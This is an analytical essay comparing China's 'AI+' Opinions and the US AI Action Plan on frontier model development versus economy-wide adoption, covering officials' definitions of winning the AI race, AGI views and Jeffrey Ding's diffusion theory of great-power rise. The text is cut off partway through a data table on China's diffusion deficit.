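# China's AI+ strategy and America's AI Action Plan: spreading AI through the economy or leading at the frontier

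## The two plans and the terms used to compare them

On 23 July 2025 the White House released a national plan for artificial intelligence (AI), *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (the Action Plan). On 26 August China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its own plan, the "Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the 'Artificial Intelligence+' Initiative" (the AI+ Opinions). Each government wants, to some degree, both to build the most capable AI in the world and to put AI to work across the whole economy. Many analysts oversimplify by reading the American plan as a bid for the first goal and the Chinese plan as a bid for the second, and most of the argument over the two plans starts from that reading.

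### Five terms

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data, like the one behind ChatGPT. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in March 2023, but newer models have since overtaken it. A country therefore stays at the frontier only if its companies keep training better models.

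*Compute* means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Under its "East-West Compute Transfer" programme, the Chinese government is building compute in the west of the country, where land and electricity are cheap, to support data centres on the crowded east coast. US export controls restrict the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese buyers.

A developer can keep a finished model on its own servers and sell access to it, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A model with published weights is an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download, run and alter. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines without sending patients' records to an outside company.

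*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into regular, productive use by firms, public bodies and people. Matt Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, recalls that millions of Chinese restaurants, nail salons and drivers began taking orders and payments through apps such as WeChat and Meituan, and that many of them earned more without inventing anything.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. A single system that could keep a company's books, design a bridge and draft a contract as well as competent professionals would come close to what most people mean by AGI. Researchers have not agreed on a test for it.

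### The Action Plan

The American plan began with the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025, three days into his term. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave three officials 180 days to draw up a plan for doing so: the president's science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July, a day after the deadline, under the names of the men who then held those posts: Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio. More than 10,000 people and organisations had answered a public request for ideas, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

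America's AI Action Plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Each heading is followed by a paragraph or two of argument and then a list of "recommended policy actions". There are over 90 of these, according to Steakin's ABC News report, *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (2025). Many are small and specific and name a lead agency. For example, the plan recommends that the Treasury issue guidance that many AI training courses qualify as a tax-free benefit from an employer, and that an office of the Commerce Department bring companies together to help small businesses adopt open-weight models. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classes the document as applying mainly to the government and not to private companies.

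The American plan is not legislation and comes with no new money. Dean Ball, who worked on it at the White House, wrote on release day in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan* that agencies could take the steps "with existing funding and statutory authorities" over the next one to three years. CSET cautioned that the key proposals are only proposals, limited to what the federal government can do with the tools it has.

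The American plan's recommendations get their force from the president's authority over the agencies. On the day the plan was released, Trump signed three executive orders that turned some of them into instructions. One speeds up permits for data centres, another promotes exports of American AI technology, and the third bars the government from buying models that the administration considers ideologically biased. The export order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to set up a programme. A recommendation without an order depends more on the agency's goodwill. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan*, a newsletter's comparison of the two documents, predicts extensive negotiation with officials who do not necessarily share the White House's views.

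### The AI+ Opinions

China's plan, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), is an instruction addressed to all provincial governments and all ministries and commissions. The plus sign means adding AI to a sector, as in "AI+ energy", and is copied from the "Internet+" campaign of 2015. The plan covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation.

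It also set targets for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents, which should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The devices include connected cars, AI phones, robots and wearables, and an agent is a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The State Council did not define what these percentages are a share of. The goal for 2035, which has no number, is for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

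The State Council dated the AI+ Opinions 21 August 2025 and made them public on 26 August. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), which the Chinese government's English website carried the next day, confirms the release date. ChinaTalk gives 28 August, but it also counts 34 days between the American plan of 23 July and the Chinese one, which would put the release on 26 August.

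The AI+ plan lists only the State Council as author. Its last section puts the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, in charge of coordination, and Sheehan reports that the NDRC also wrote the text. ChinaTalk infers from the lack of other credits that the whole bureaucracy contributed. Both accounts could be true. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has spoken publicly about taking part in the drafting, so at least one person outside the NDRC contributed.

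"Opinions" are a recognised type of Chinese government document, but it is hard to say how far they bind anyone. Patel (2026), in *Q&A*, an explainer on a set of climate opinions for the website Carbon Brief, says they set out broad principles for lower levels of government to turn into concrete policies. By implication, the recommendations are non-binding, and their weight depends on who issued them. Jamie Horsley, in *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents*, adds that official documents ranking below laws, regulations and rules fall outside China's Legislation Law but are still considered generally binding. A mayor who did nothing about AI+ would probably break no statute, but it would be unwise, more for career reasons than legal ones.

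### Call and response

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls plans of this kind "call-and-response" policies. The leadership's call is a document with grand goals and hundreds of things to "promote" and "encourage". Officials everywhere learn from it that the technology is now a priority, and that they can expect better performance marks and faster promotion for doing almost anything to advance it. Companies and investors respond too, because they expect subsidies and favourable rules in the chosen sector. Sheehan compares the result to an American executive order, if such orders were vaguer and could also influence local officials, venture capitalists, university presidents and parents thinking about what their children should study.

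Sheehan collected some of the responses to the national AI plan of 2017. A police branch in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan (about $437,000) on software that tracks people through security cameras. A university in Shandong opened a centre for medical and marine AI. The party chief of a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI venture fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that moved in. Many such projects were wasteful individually, but Sheehan argues that they can be worthwhile in aggregate if the technology is useful enough in enough places, and that both the 2015 and the 2017 campaigns did speed things up. Sheehan bases this partly on watching both campaigns at close range, and concedes that no one can fully separate the effect of a policy from existing momentum. ChinaTalk is warier of campaigns in general and counts as many disasters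 as successes among them, with Zero Covid the latest disaster.

The vagueness suits a style of government that the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang calls "directed improvisation", in which the centre steers and local officials work out what to do. She uses the term for Chinese government since 1979. *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which Ang co-wrote, sorts the paragraphs of some 337,000 central documents by the signal they send to officials. Phrases such as "encourages, supports" amount to permission. A call to promote a technology by "tailoring to local contexts" means that officials should go ahead but be flexible. In the paper's example of a command, officials must hit a target by any means necessary, and their performance rating depends on it. The corpus ends in March 2023, before the AI+ Opinions, but the categories fit.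 The State Council "encourages" firms to build AI into their planning and asks every region to "tailor implementation to local conditions", and it attached no penalty to the 70% target.

Within weeks of AI+'s release, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and the National Energy Administration issued *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025). The industry ministry, MIIT (2026), and several other agencies posted opinions on AI in manufacturing in January 2026. That spring, the Ministry of Education issued its *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) for schools and universities.

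Chongqing, a province-level municipality in the south-west, went further than the central government had asked. The Chongqing Municipal Government's AI+ action plan of December 2025, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), promises to pass 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national date, and 80% by 2027. The city also changed an incentive for its state-owned firms, whose AI investment now counts as profit in the city's appraisals if they book it as research spending. The municipal government's five-year AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), repeats the national target of 90% for 2030. This is how an ambitious official would behave on Sheehan's account. The promises are evidence that the central government's signal reached Chongqing, but not yet that anyone there uses AI more.

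The mechanism also depends on money. Local governments need cash for subsidies and pilot projects, and private investors have to believe that following the state will make them rich. In September 2025, Sheehan doubted that either condition still held. Chinese government revenue had fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19%, and private investment in Chinese AI companies had fallen from roughly $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Officials still have permission to experiment, since one who tries something with AI and fails can now point to a State Council document that asks for tolerance of trial and error.

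The American plan assigns tasks to particular agencies. If the Treasury never issues its guidance on training courses, for example, it is clear which item has failed and which agency to ask about it. The AI+ Opinions seldom assign a task to a particular ministry, but they give tens of thousands of officials a reason to act, because officials study them for hints about what will help them win promotion. A mayor in Ohio would gain nothing by reading the Action Plan that way. Local plans in China add more detail. Chongqing's lists the responsible city departments in brackets after nearly every item, much as the White House's plan names lead agencies.

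### A different Chinese plan with a similar name

Several well-known comparisons set the Action Plan beside a different Chinese text, the Global AI Governance Action Plan. Premier Li Qiang presented it at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the American release and a month before the AI+ Opinions. It has thirteen points and concerns international cooperation, standards and norms. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, six of the think tank's experts compare these "dueling" action plans. They conclude from the Chinese plan, among other things, that Beijing is courting developing countries and wants to work through the United Nations.

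Those findings concern Chinese diplomacy and have little bearing on whether China puts using AI at home ahead of competing to build the best model. The 70% target is in the AI+ Opinions, not in the text on diplomacy. The two texts are easy to confuse because the Chinese word translated as "initiative" in the title of the AI+ Opinions also means "action", and because global cooperation, the last of the six AI+ fields, covers some of the same topics.

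Even when analysts compare the right two documents, they disagree about whether national advantage comes from having the best models or from using AI most widely. Suppose American companies keep the best models, while Chinese factories, hospitals and offices make more use of somewhat worse ones. Some analysts expect the United States to come out richer and stronger, while others expect China to.

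## What the two documents say on frontier models and on adoption

The AI+ Opinions fit the common view that they are mostly about using AI models fairly well. The Action Plan's tone fits the common view that it is mostly about building better models, but what the White House asked agencies to do fits that view much less.

The White House opened its plan by describing a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI, likened this to the space race, and promised a "roadmap to victory". The State Council named no rival, though it wrote that China would "take the lead" in combining AI with its six fields by 2027. ChinaTalk reads the Chinese document as showing China competing mainly with itself. ChinaTalk also counted 24 uses of "national security" in the American plan and one in the Chinese. A few of the 24 are names and titles, such as the National Security Council, but the gap is still wide without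 them.

Neither the State Council's Chinese text nor the White House plan uses a term for AGI, and the White House plan doesn't mention "superintelligence" either. ChinaTalk contrasts the Chinese document's focus on applications with "abstract visions of 'AGI'". Pethokoukis (2025), in *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, credits the administration with being honest that it had written a competitiveness policy rather than a guide to a world of superintelligence. Insurance Journal's *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) is more critical of the omission, treating it as a failure to study what happens when AI systems reach that level.

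| Subject | Action Plan (United States) | AI+ Opinions (China) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier research | One recommendation on new AI "paradigms"; three more on making models easier to understand and control | One short item on theory, model design and efficient training; another on chips and very large computing clusters |
| Adoption | "Try-first" culture, regulatory sandboxes, AI tools for federal staff, military use; no numerical target | Six fields that cover most of the economy; 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
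| Open models | Models "founded on American values"; easier access to compute for start-ups and academics | Course credit and career recognition for open-source work; projects with international influence |
| Data | Scientific datasets; secure access to federal data | Property rights, copyright, payment for data, a data-labelling industry |
| Jobs | Retraining, apprenticeships, studies of displacement | Skills training, employment-risk assessments, AI agents where labour is short |
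| National security | Military and intelligence use; tests of frontier models for weapons and cyber risks | One mention, under domestic governance; nothing on the military |
| Exports | Packages of American technology for allies; tighter chip controls | Open technology and help for developing countries, with the United Nations in the main role |

### Frontier research

America's AI Action Plan has a separate section on frontier research, "Advance the Science of AI". It consists of two sentences and one recommendation, which is that agencies should prioritise research that keeps America ahead in discovering new approaches to AI. The three sections on adoption contain fifteen recommendations, although one of them concerns the frontier, as it asks the intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects. The imbalance is still striking, because analysts often describe the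 plan as a bid for the best model.

Counting recommendations is a crude measure of priorities, though, and here it understates what frontier developers stood to gain. Companies that train the largest models need electricity, land and permits more than they need research grants. The White House proposed to exempt many data-centre projects from full environmental review, open federal land to them, and connect new power sources to the grid faster. It also promised to remove regulations that slow AI development. These measures help a company both train bigger models and serve more customers with the models it already has, so they don't show which goal the administration cared about more.

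The State Council's document suggests that the Chinese government has some interest in frontier AI. Its four-sentence item on models calls for basic theoretical research, new model architectures, more efficient ways to train and run models, and better tests of what they can do. It also calls for "multi-path technology exploration", which means supporting several technical approaches instead of only one. The item on compute calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, the sort of facility in which companies train frontier models. Under talent, the State Council encourages researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories" and supports paying them in shares and stock options.

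The layout of the Chinese document supports the common contrast better than any single clause does. The State Council listed the six fields of application first, as "key initiatives", and then put models, data, chips and talent under "basic support capabilities". It presented better models as something that applications require. The White House began its first pillar by stating that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", and added in the same sentence that it must also lead in applying them.

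The two governments also worried about different risks. The White House wanted officials to test frontier models for their potential use in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because it expected adversaries to soon have models as dangerous as America's are today. The State Council listed opaque models, made-up answers and biased algorithms, which are problems for people trying to use existing AI in a bank or a hospital. This difference is stronger evidence for the common view than the amount of space either government gave to research, because it suggests that American officials expected new models to bring new and strategically important abilities.

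AI for science falls somewhere between the frontier and adoption, and both governments gave it a prominent place. The State Council listed it first among its six fields and promised to speed up "from zero to one" discoveries and build large models for scientific work. The White House proposed automated laboratories where AI could help design experiments and machines would carry them out. It argued that AI predictions are of little use unless scientists can also run many more experiments.

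### Adoption

America's AI Action Plan begins its section on adoption by saying that the bottleneck is not necessarily the availability of models or tools but the "limited and slow adoption of AI", particularly in large, established organisations. It singles out healthcare, where it blames distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards. In response, it calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry.

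The main instrument is the regulatory sandbox, an arrangement in which a regulator lets companies test a product under supervision without applying every rule. The White House suggested that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission set these up, and that the companies taking part share their data and results. The federal standards agency would also gather companies and researchers in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture to write standards and to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. (ChinaTalk writes that the White House did not call out agriculture, which is true of the headings but not of the text.)

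The White House went further within the government, recommending that every agency be required to provide access to frontier language models, with training, for all employees whose work could benefit. This is the closest American counterpart to the Chinese targets, although it has no date or percentage. The Defense Department would list tasks suitable for automation and try to switch permanently to the AI version of each task it automated successfully.

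The Defense Department would also work with the intelligence agencies to keep a current comparison of how far the national security establishments of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI. At least part of the American government therefore sees adoption as a race too. But the comparison would not cover civilian industry, so it would not show whether Chinese steelworks had overtaken American ones in using AI.

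ChinaTalk sees the sharpest difference between the documents in their approach to adoption. It describes the Chinese approach as trying AI everywhere first and looking for results afterwards, and the American one as more careful, with trials and measurements before wider use. The texts support this. The State Council's list runs from crop breeding and elderly care to research methods in philosophy, and the State Council also calls for rules that tolerate trial and error. The White House mostly proposed to remove obstacles and produce evidence, leaving each company to decide whether to adopt AI. The American method may well be better for a hospital, since a bad diagnostic tool can do a lot of harm before anyone measures it, but waiting for a federal study seems unnecessary for a warehouse or a travel agency.

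Some analysts go further and argue that the two strategies are converging. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* finds that both governments now want faster adoption at home, more exports, support for open models, and risk management that does not slow development. It describes the focus on adoption as a change of direction for both. The Biden administration had treated better frontier models as strategically critical and based much of its chip policy on the idea that AI might soon start improving itself rapidly. China had spent several years on crackdowns and content controls before turning to AI as a source of growth.

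This argument rests on China's diplomatic plan for global governance, not on the AI+ Opinions. On adoption, this makes little difference, because the AI+ Opinions support the same conclusion more strongly. However, the two countries share aims but give their officials different incentives, since no American official's career depends on how many people in the district use AI.

### Open models, data and jobs

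Both governments regard open-weight models as a way to gain influence abroad. The White House wrote that such models could become global standards and therefore have "geostrategic value". To encourage them, it proposed giving academics and start-ups easier access to compute. These groups often have to sign long contracts with the largest cloud companies, and the White House hoped that a financial market for compute, like those for oil or wheat, would let them buy smaller amounts. It left each developer to decide whether to publish a model's weights.

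The State Council relied more on career incentives, encouraging universities to count contributions to open-source projects toward students' degrees and teachers' professional recognition. It also wanted some of those projects to gain international influence. Both provisions concern the frontier as well as adoption, because a good open-weight model can be close to the frontier, and its developer gives it away so that more people will use it.

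The Chinese document is more ambitious on data. The State Council counts abundant data among China's advantages, and it wants to let people own, price and sell data and to compensate those whose data proves valuable. It also supports companies that label data for training, which ChinaTalk points out can create jobs in poorer regions. The White House concentrates on scientific data. It concedes that other countries, including adversaries, have "raced ahead" in collecting it, and proposes, among other things, to explore sequencing the genomes of living things on federal land. Its plan does not address whether a company may train a model on copyrighted work without permission, which Georgetown Law called a surprising snub to the AI industry.

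Both documents are vague about jobs. The White House promised that AI would complement Americans' work, not replace it, but also proposed a research centre to track AI's effects on jobs and rapid retraining for people who lose theirs to AI. It expected many new jobs for electricians and other tradespeople who build data centres. The State Council asked for assessments of the risk to employment, and for the use of AI in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. It also wanted service companies to explore combining "unmanned" and human services.

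ChinaTalk reads the passage on services as a sign that Beijing may be willing to sacrifice workers again, as it did when state-owned firms laid off 34 million people between 1995 and 2001. The precedent is serious, but the passage's wording is weak evidence, because a restaurant that replaced its cashier with a screen and kept its waiters would also fit it.

### Security and exports

The AI+ Opinions mention national security once, in a passage on disaster prevention, policing and public safety. ChinaTalk concludes that the Chinese document focuses on domestic threats, while the American one focuses mostly on foreign ones. The AI+ Opinions do not mention the military, whereas the White House plan has a section on it. The American plan also proposes data centres secure enough to resist foreign intelligence services and guaranteed military access to commercial compute in an emergency.

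Some of the difference in tone between the two texts probably comes from their scope. The White House put industrial, diplomatic and military policy into one publication. The AI+ Opinions are an economic document coordinated by an economic planning agency, and they would be an odd place to announce plans for military AI. The difference therefore doesn't show that China is less interested in military AI, and ChinaTalk thinks the People's Liberation Army almost certainly has plans for it.

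The White House wanted to sell a "full AI technology stack", meaning chips, models, software, applications and standards, to any country willing to join what it called America's AI alliance. It feared that countries unable to buy American AI would turn to America's rivals. Groups of companies would propose complete packages to the Commerce Department, and federal lenders such as the Export-Import Bank would help arrange the deals. The White House also wanted to keep advanced chips from adversaries by checking where chips are after they are sold, extending export controls to the components of chipmaking machines, and threatening tariffs on allies that supply adversaries with what America withholds.

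The State Council made its offer to a wider group and attached no condition about alliances. It called AI an international public good and promised to help developing countries build their own abilities. China's plan for global governance contains a fuller version of this offer, which Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, calls something like a charm offensive, aimed at getting developing countries, and perhaps others, to adopt the Chinese model. The American government cared more openly about diffusion on this subject than on any other in the table, although it meant diffusion abroad.

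### What American officials meant by winning

Members of the administration often explained in 2025 what winning the AI race would mean, and most of their answers were about sales. David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto, said on his podcast that he defined winning as the moment when "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack", as Axios' *Trump's America-First AI risk* (2025) reported in June. According to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025), he said in Pittsburgh on 15 July that if American companies had perhaps 80% of the AI market in five years, "it means we won". He added that if the Chinese company Huawei had 80%, America would have done something very wrong.

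Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, gave the same answer that September, saying "the metric is market share" (Axios, *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025). A day or so earlier, he had said that the world should use American chips and models rather than Chinese ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership*, 2025). His example was an agreement under which partners in the United Arab Emirates would build data centres and fill them with American chips.

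Officials also wanted the best models. In remarks reported by CIO Dive, Sacks said winning meant out-innovating the competition, building the most infrastructure and having the biggest ecosystem. But in the plan's introduction, the White House tied victory to the ecosystem's size, writing that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". Better models help build such an ecosystem, as do low prices, easy financing and chips that arrive on time.

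Sacks defended the word "diffusion". The Biden administration had written a "diffusion rule" that limited how many advanced chips other countries could buy, and the Trump administration dropped it. According to MeriTalk, Sacks said diffusion had been "a dirty word" under the old approach, but it "is how technology companies win". This quotation is easy to misuse, because a country could do very well at the kind of diffusion Sacks meant and badly at the kind in the AI+ Opinions. Sacks was talking about foreign customers for American chips, while the AI+ Opinions are mainly about Chinese factories, schools and clinics.

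Sacks has also applied the repeated figure of 80% to different measures. In Pittsburgh he used it for the market share of American companies, but in MeriTalk's report he used it for the share of the world's compute that runs on American technology. Krishnan suggested counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, but Axios pointed out that this is hard to do for Chinese systems. These measures could move in opposite directions. For example, a start-up in Nairobi that ran a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips would raise the American share of compute and the Chinese share of models.

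The administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip to China, which Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* contrasts with the Action Plan's promise to close loopholes in export controls. Krishnan defended the sales in terms of market share in chips, saying that America sold only older chips, in limited numbers, and that each sale took revenue from Huawei. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had argued earlier at the same Axios event that even older chips help Chinese companies improve their models, and so eventually reduce America's share of the market for models.

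Sacks and Krishnan did not expect AGI within a few years. Officials who did would probably have chosen a different test from market share in 2030. In an August 2025 post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted, Sacks rejected the prediction that one leading model would improve itself so fast that it left all others behind. He argued that the leading models had similar scores, kept overtaking each other, and were becoming more specialised. In a passage that Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes, he added that five American companies were competing at the frontier and that open models offered 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost. If he was right about the cost, many customers would choose something cheaper than the best model, and leading at the frontier would not be enough to win by his own standard of market share.

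Krishnan went further and called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". Zvi (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, objected that the only reason Krishnan had given was OpenAI's GPT-5, whose launch was botched but whose abilities were in line with the existing trend. The objection is strong because a single disappointing release might rule out AGI within six months or a year, but it provides very little evidence about the next five years, the period over which Sacks proposed to measure success.

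### Governments and companies

The American drive for AGI comes mainly from companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he had decided the term was not useful, according to Goldman (2025) in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who study AI governance, write in The Wire China that the leading developers are together investing hundreds of billions of dollars in reaching AGI. They say the race is "being run between U.S. companies", which cite the danger of Chinese AGI when they ask Washington for energy, lighter regulation and access to copyrighted data. They found the Trump administration more sceptical about AGI than its predecessor and more concerned with the position of American technology in the world.

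Many comparisons overlook this distinction. They take the Chinese goal from a State Council document and the American goal from the ambitions of OpenAI or Anthropic, then report that America is chasing AGI while China builds useful applications. Part of that contrast comes from comparing a cabinet with technology companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke come close to the same problem, since their case that China is not racing rests largely on the views of its leaders and policy advisers, while the racers on the American side are companies.

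The gap between the two countries narrows if we compare only their governments. In the summer of 2025 neither government's plan mentioned AGI or proposed a national project to build it, although some American commissions and think tanks had asked for one. Both plans promised more compute, open models and wider use of AI. The White House wrote far more about beating a rival and gave the most powerful models a higher priority, while the State Council set targets for AI use and covered much more of everyday life.

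A comparison of companies would set OpenAI, Anthropic and Google beside DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The AI+ Opinions do not show what those Chinese companies are trying to build, and several of them have said they are pursuing AGI. The Chinese government's position can also change after the 2025 Opinions, and its 2026 Five-Year Plan contains a sentence on AGI.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, would object to separating the American state from its companies so neatly. It describes the US government under both Biden and Trump as "chief enabler" of the firms racing to AGI, through investment, executive power and a refusal to regulate. Much of this is right, because a power station built to help America win will run a company's training cluster whether or not anyone in the White House believes in AGI. But the government did not adopt all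 of the companies' wishes, as its silence on copyright shows. China's support could also help companies pursue AGI, since they would benefit from the chips, computing clusters and long-term capital that the State Council promised, whatever officials in Beijing think of the goal.

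## The argument that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the most thorough case that a country gains more power by using a technology widely than by inventing it. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* came out in 2024, a year before the two plans, and is mostly about iron machinery, machine tools and computers. According to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), the book has drawn attention from Microsoft and the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak. Ding thought the United States was better placed than China to spread AI, though a comparison of the two plans might suggest the opposite.

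### From a breakthrough to national power

Ding divides technological change into invention (the first breakthrough), innovation (its first practical use) and diffusion (its spread). He told The Wire China that people who study technology and international politics often stop at innovation. That focus suits a new drug, where a lot depends on which firm is first, better than it suits a general-purpose technology such as electricity or the computer. General-purpose technologies keep improving for decades, have uses in most industries, and deliver their full benefits only after those industries have changed to accommodate them.

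Productivity gains from a new technology can take decades to arrive, so a government that judges the technology by its early effect on output may badly underestimate it. Some early uses of electricity were in lighting, but the largest productivity gains came later, from electrified factories. In an interview excerpted in South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding put the delay in the United States at four decades from the first dynamo, because engineers also had to develop complementary technologies such as the steam turbine.

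Over such a long period, the country that invents a technology has trouble keeping the advantage to itself. In his testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) cited an estimate that 93% of the growth in total factor productivity in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. (Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.) If most useful knowledge comes from abroad, a country's growth depends heavily on how well it absorbs that knowledge.

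Ding thinks a country's ability to spread a technology depends mainly on skills. Breweries, textile mills and railway workshops all need people who can make the technology work in their particular business, and no country has enough brilliant scientists to staff them all. He therefore looks at the schools and training systems that produce large numbers of competent engineers, which he calls "GPT skill infrastructure" (GPT here stands for general-purpose technology). One of his examples is Yuan Wenkai, a graduate of an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong who became an expert in automation and manages a warehouse for an Alibaba-controlled logistics firm. Yuan is unlikely to invent a new AI paradigm, but Ding thinks people like Yuan are the ones to count when judging whether a country can spread AI.

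The final step in the argument links productivity to power. A country that adopts a general-purpose technology more thoroughly than its rivals grows faster for a long time, and a larger, more productive economy can support more military and political influence. In *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, a podcast interview (Kuo, 2025), Ding summarized the argument by saying that technological leadership depends less on having the most brilliant Silicon Valley than on the channels between Silicon Valley and places like Iowa City, where he grew up.

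### The theory Ding argues against

Ding argues against *leading-sector theory*, an older account of how technology changes the balance of power. The theory holds that every industrial revolution has a new, fast-growing industry, and that the country that dominates it gains power over its rivals. In a 2025 podcast by ECIPE, a think tank in Brussels, Ding gave the usual examples of cotton textiles in Britain, chemicals in Germany, and cars or consumer electronics in Japan.

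Leading-sector theorists treat a country almost like a firm with a new product. For a while no one else can make the product, so the country exports it at a high profit and invests the money at home. Eventually other countries learn to make it too and the profits shrink, but by then the leader has grown richer and can try to dominate the next industry.

The two theories lead to different advice. A government that believes in leading sectors will try to invent first and stop its inventions from leaking abroad, and it will judge its progress by patents, research spending and the rank of its best universities. A government that agrees with Ding will train technicians, encourage common standards, and check whether small firms far from the big cities are using the technology. It will also be more patient, since it expects the gains to take decades and to come from many industries at once.

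### Britain, the United States and Japan

Ding (2024), in *The Innovation Fallacy*, sides with economic historians who attribute Britain's rise between about 1780 and 1840 more to iron machinery, which spread across a wide range of industries, than to cotton. In the usual explanation, which centers on cotton, inventions such as the spinning jenny transformed the textile industry, and Britain sold the cloth around the world. Britain's rivals had better advanced schools for scientists and engineers, but Britain had mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures and taught applied mechanics to a much broader part of society.

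The United States overtook Britain between about 1870 and 1914. On the leading-sector view, Germany should have gained the most, because its scientists and firms led the new chemical industry. Ding attributes America's success to machine tools, which cut and shaped metal and wood so precisely that parts became interchangeable. The owner of a broken rifle could replace one part instead of the whole rifle. Manufacturers used the same methods to make sewing machines and bicycles.

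In 1907, the United States had more than twice as much machine horsepower per manufacturing worker as Britain or Germany, although its machines were not the most sophisticated in the world. Ding attributes this lead to land-grant colleges, technical institutes and the standardisation of parts such as screw threads. He finds a similar pattern in chemistry, where American universities helped build a profession of chemical engineers who applied the same methods to glass, ceramics, food processing and oil refining.

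The horsepower figure is good evidence that American industry adopted machinery more thoroughly, but it doesn't show that engineering schools were the reason. The United States also had high wages, plentiful natural resources and a very large domestic market. Each would give a factory owner a reason to buy machines, however many engineers the country trained.

Japan is the most useful case because the two theories predict different outcomes. By the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them, but it never did. Ding attributes this to Japan falling far behind in adopting computers across its economy, largely because it trained and attracted too few software engineers. American firms computerised faster, and the United States had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

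The reviews in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal Asia Policy with a reply by Ding, disagree about how strongly the Japanese case supports his argument. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen consider it strong support, since Japan had the leading sectors and still did not become the leading economy. David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to catch up because its population was too small. He also blames political complacency, pointing out that Japan's economy grew by less than 1% a year between 1990 and 2019 while its leaders put off reforms.

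Ding replied that the Japanese challenge was real. In the early 1990s, Japan's income per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output about 71%. This reasonably answers the objection about population, although Japan had about half as many people and would still have needed twice America's income per person to match the size of its economy. It answers the objection about politics less well. Japan's long slump also followed the collapse of a huge property and stock-market bubble, and slow computerisation is only one of several possible reasons the slump lasted. The case is strong evidence against leading-sector theory, but it gives only moderate support to Ding's alternative.

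### China's "diffusion deficit"

*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) applies the theory to China. A country has a diffusion deficit when it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. Ding's earlier example is the Soviet Union. Outside observers overestimated its technological strength because they looked mainly at its ability to innovate.

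To measure the deficit, Ding took the Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries by the World Intellectual Property Organization, and split some of its indicators into two groups. The innovation group includes the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. The diffusion group includes the strength of links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world rank within each group. Ding gave the Senate the results along with several other measures:

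| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average world rank on innovation indicators, 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world rank on diffusion indicators, 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| World rank for access to and use of information technology, 2017 | 83rd | 16th |
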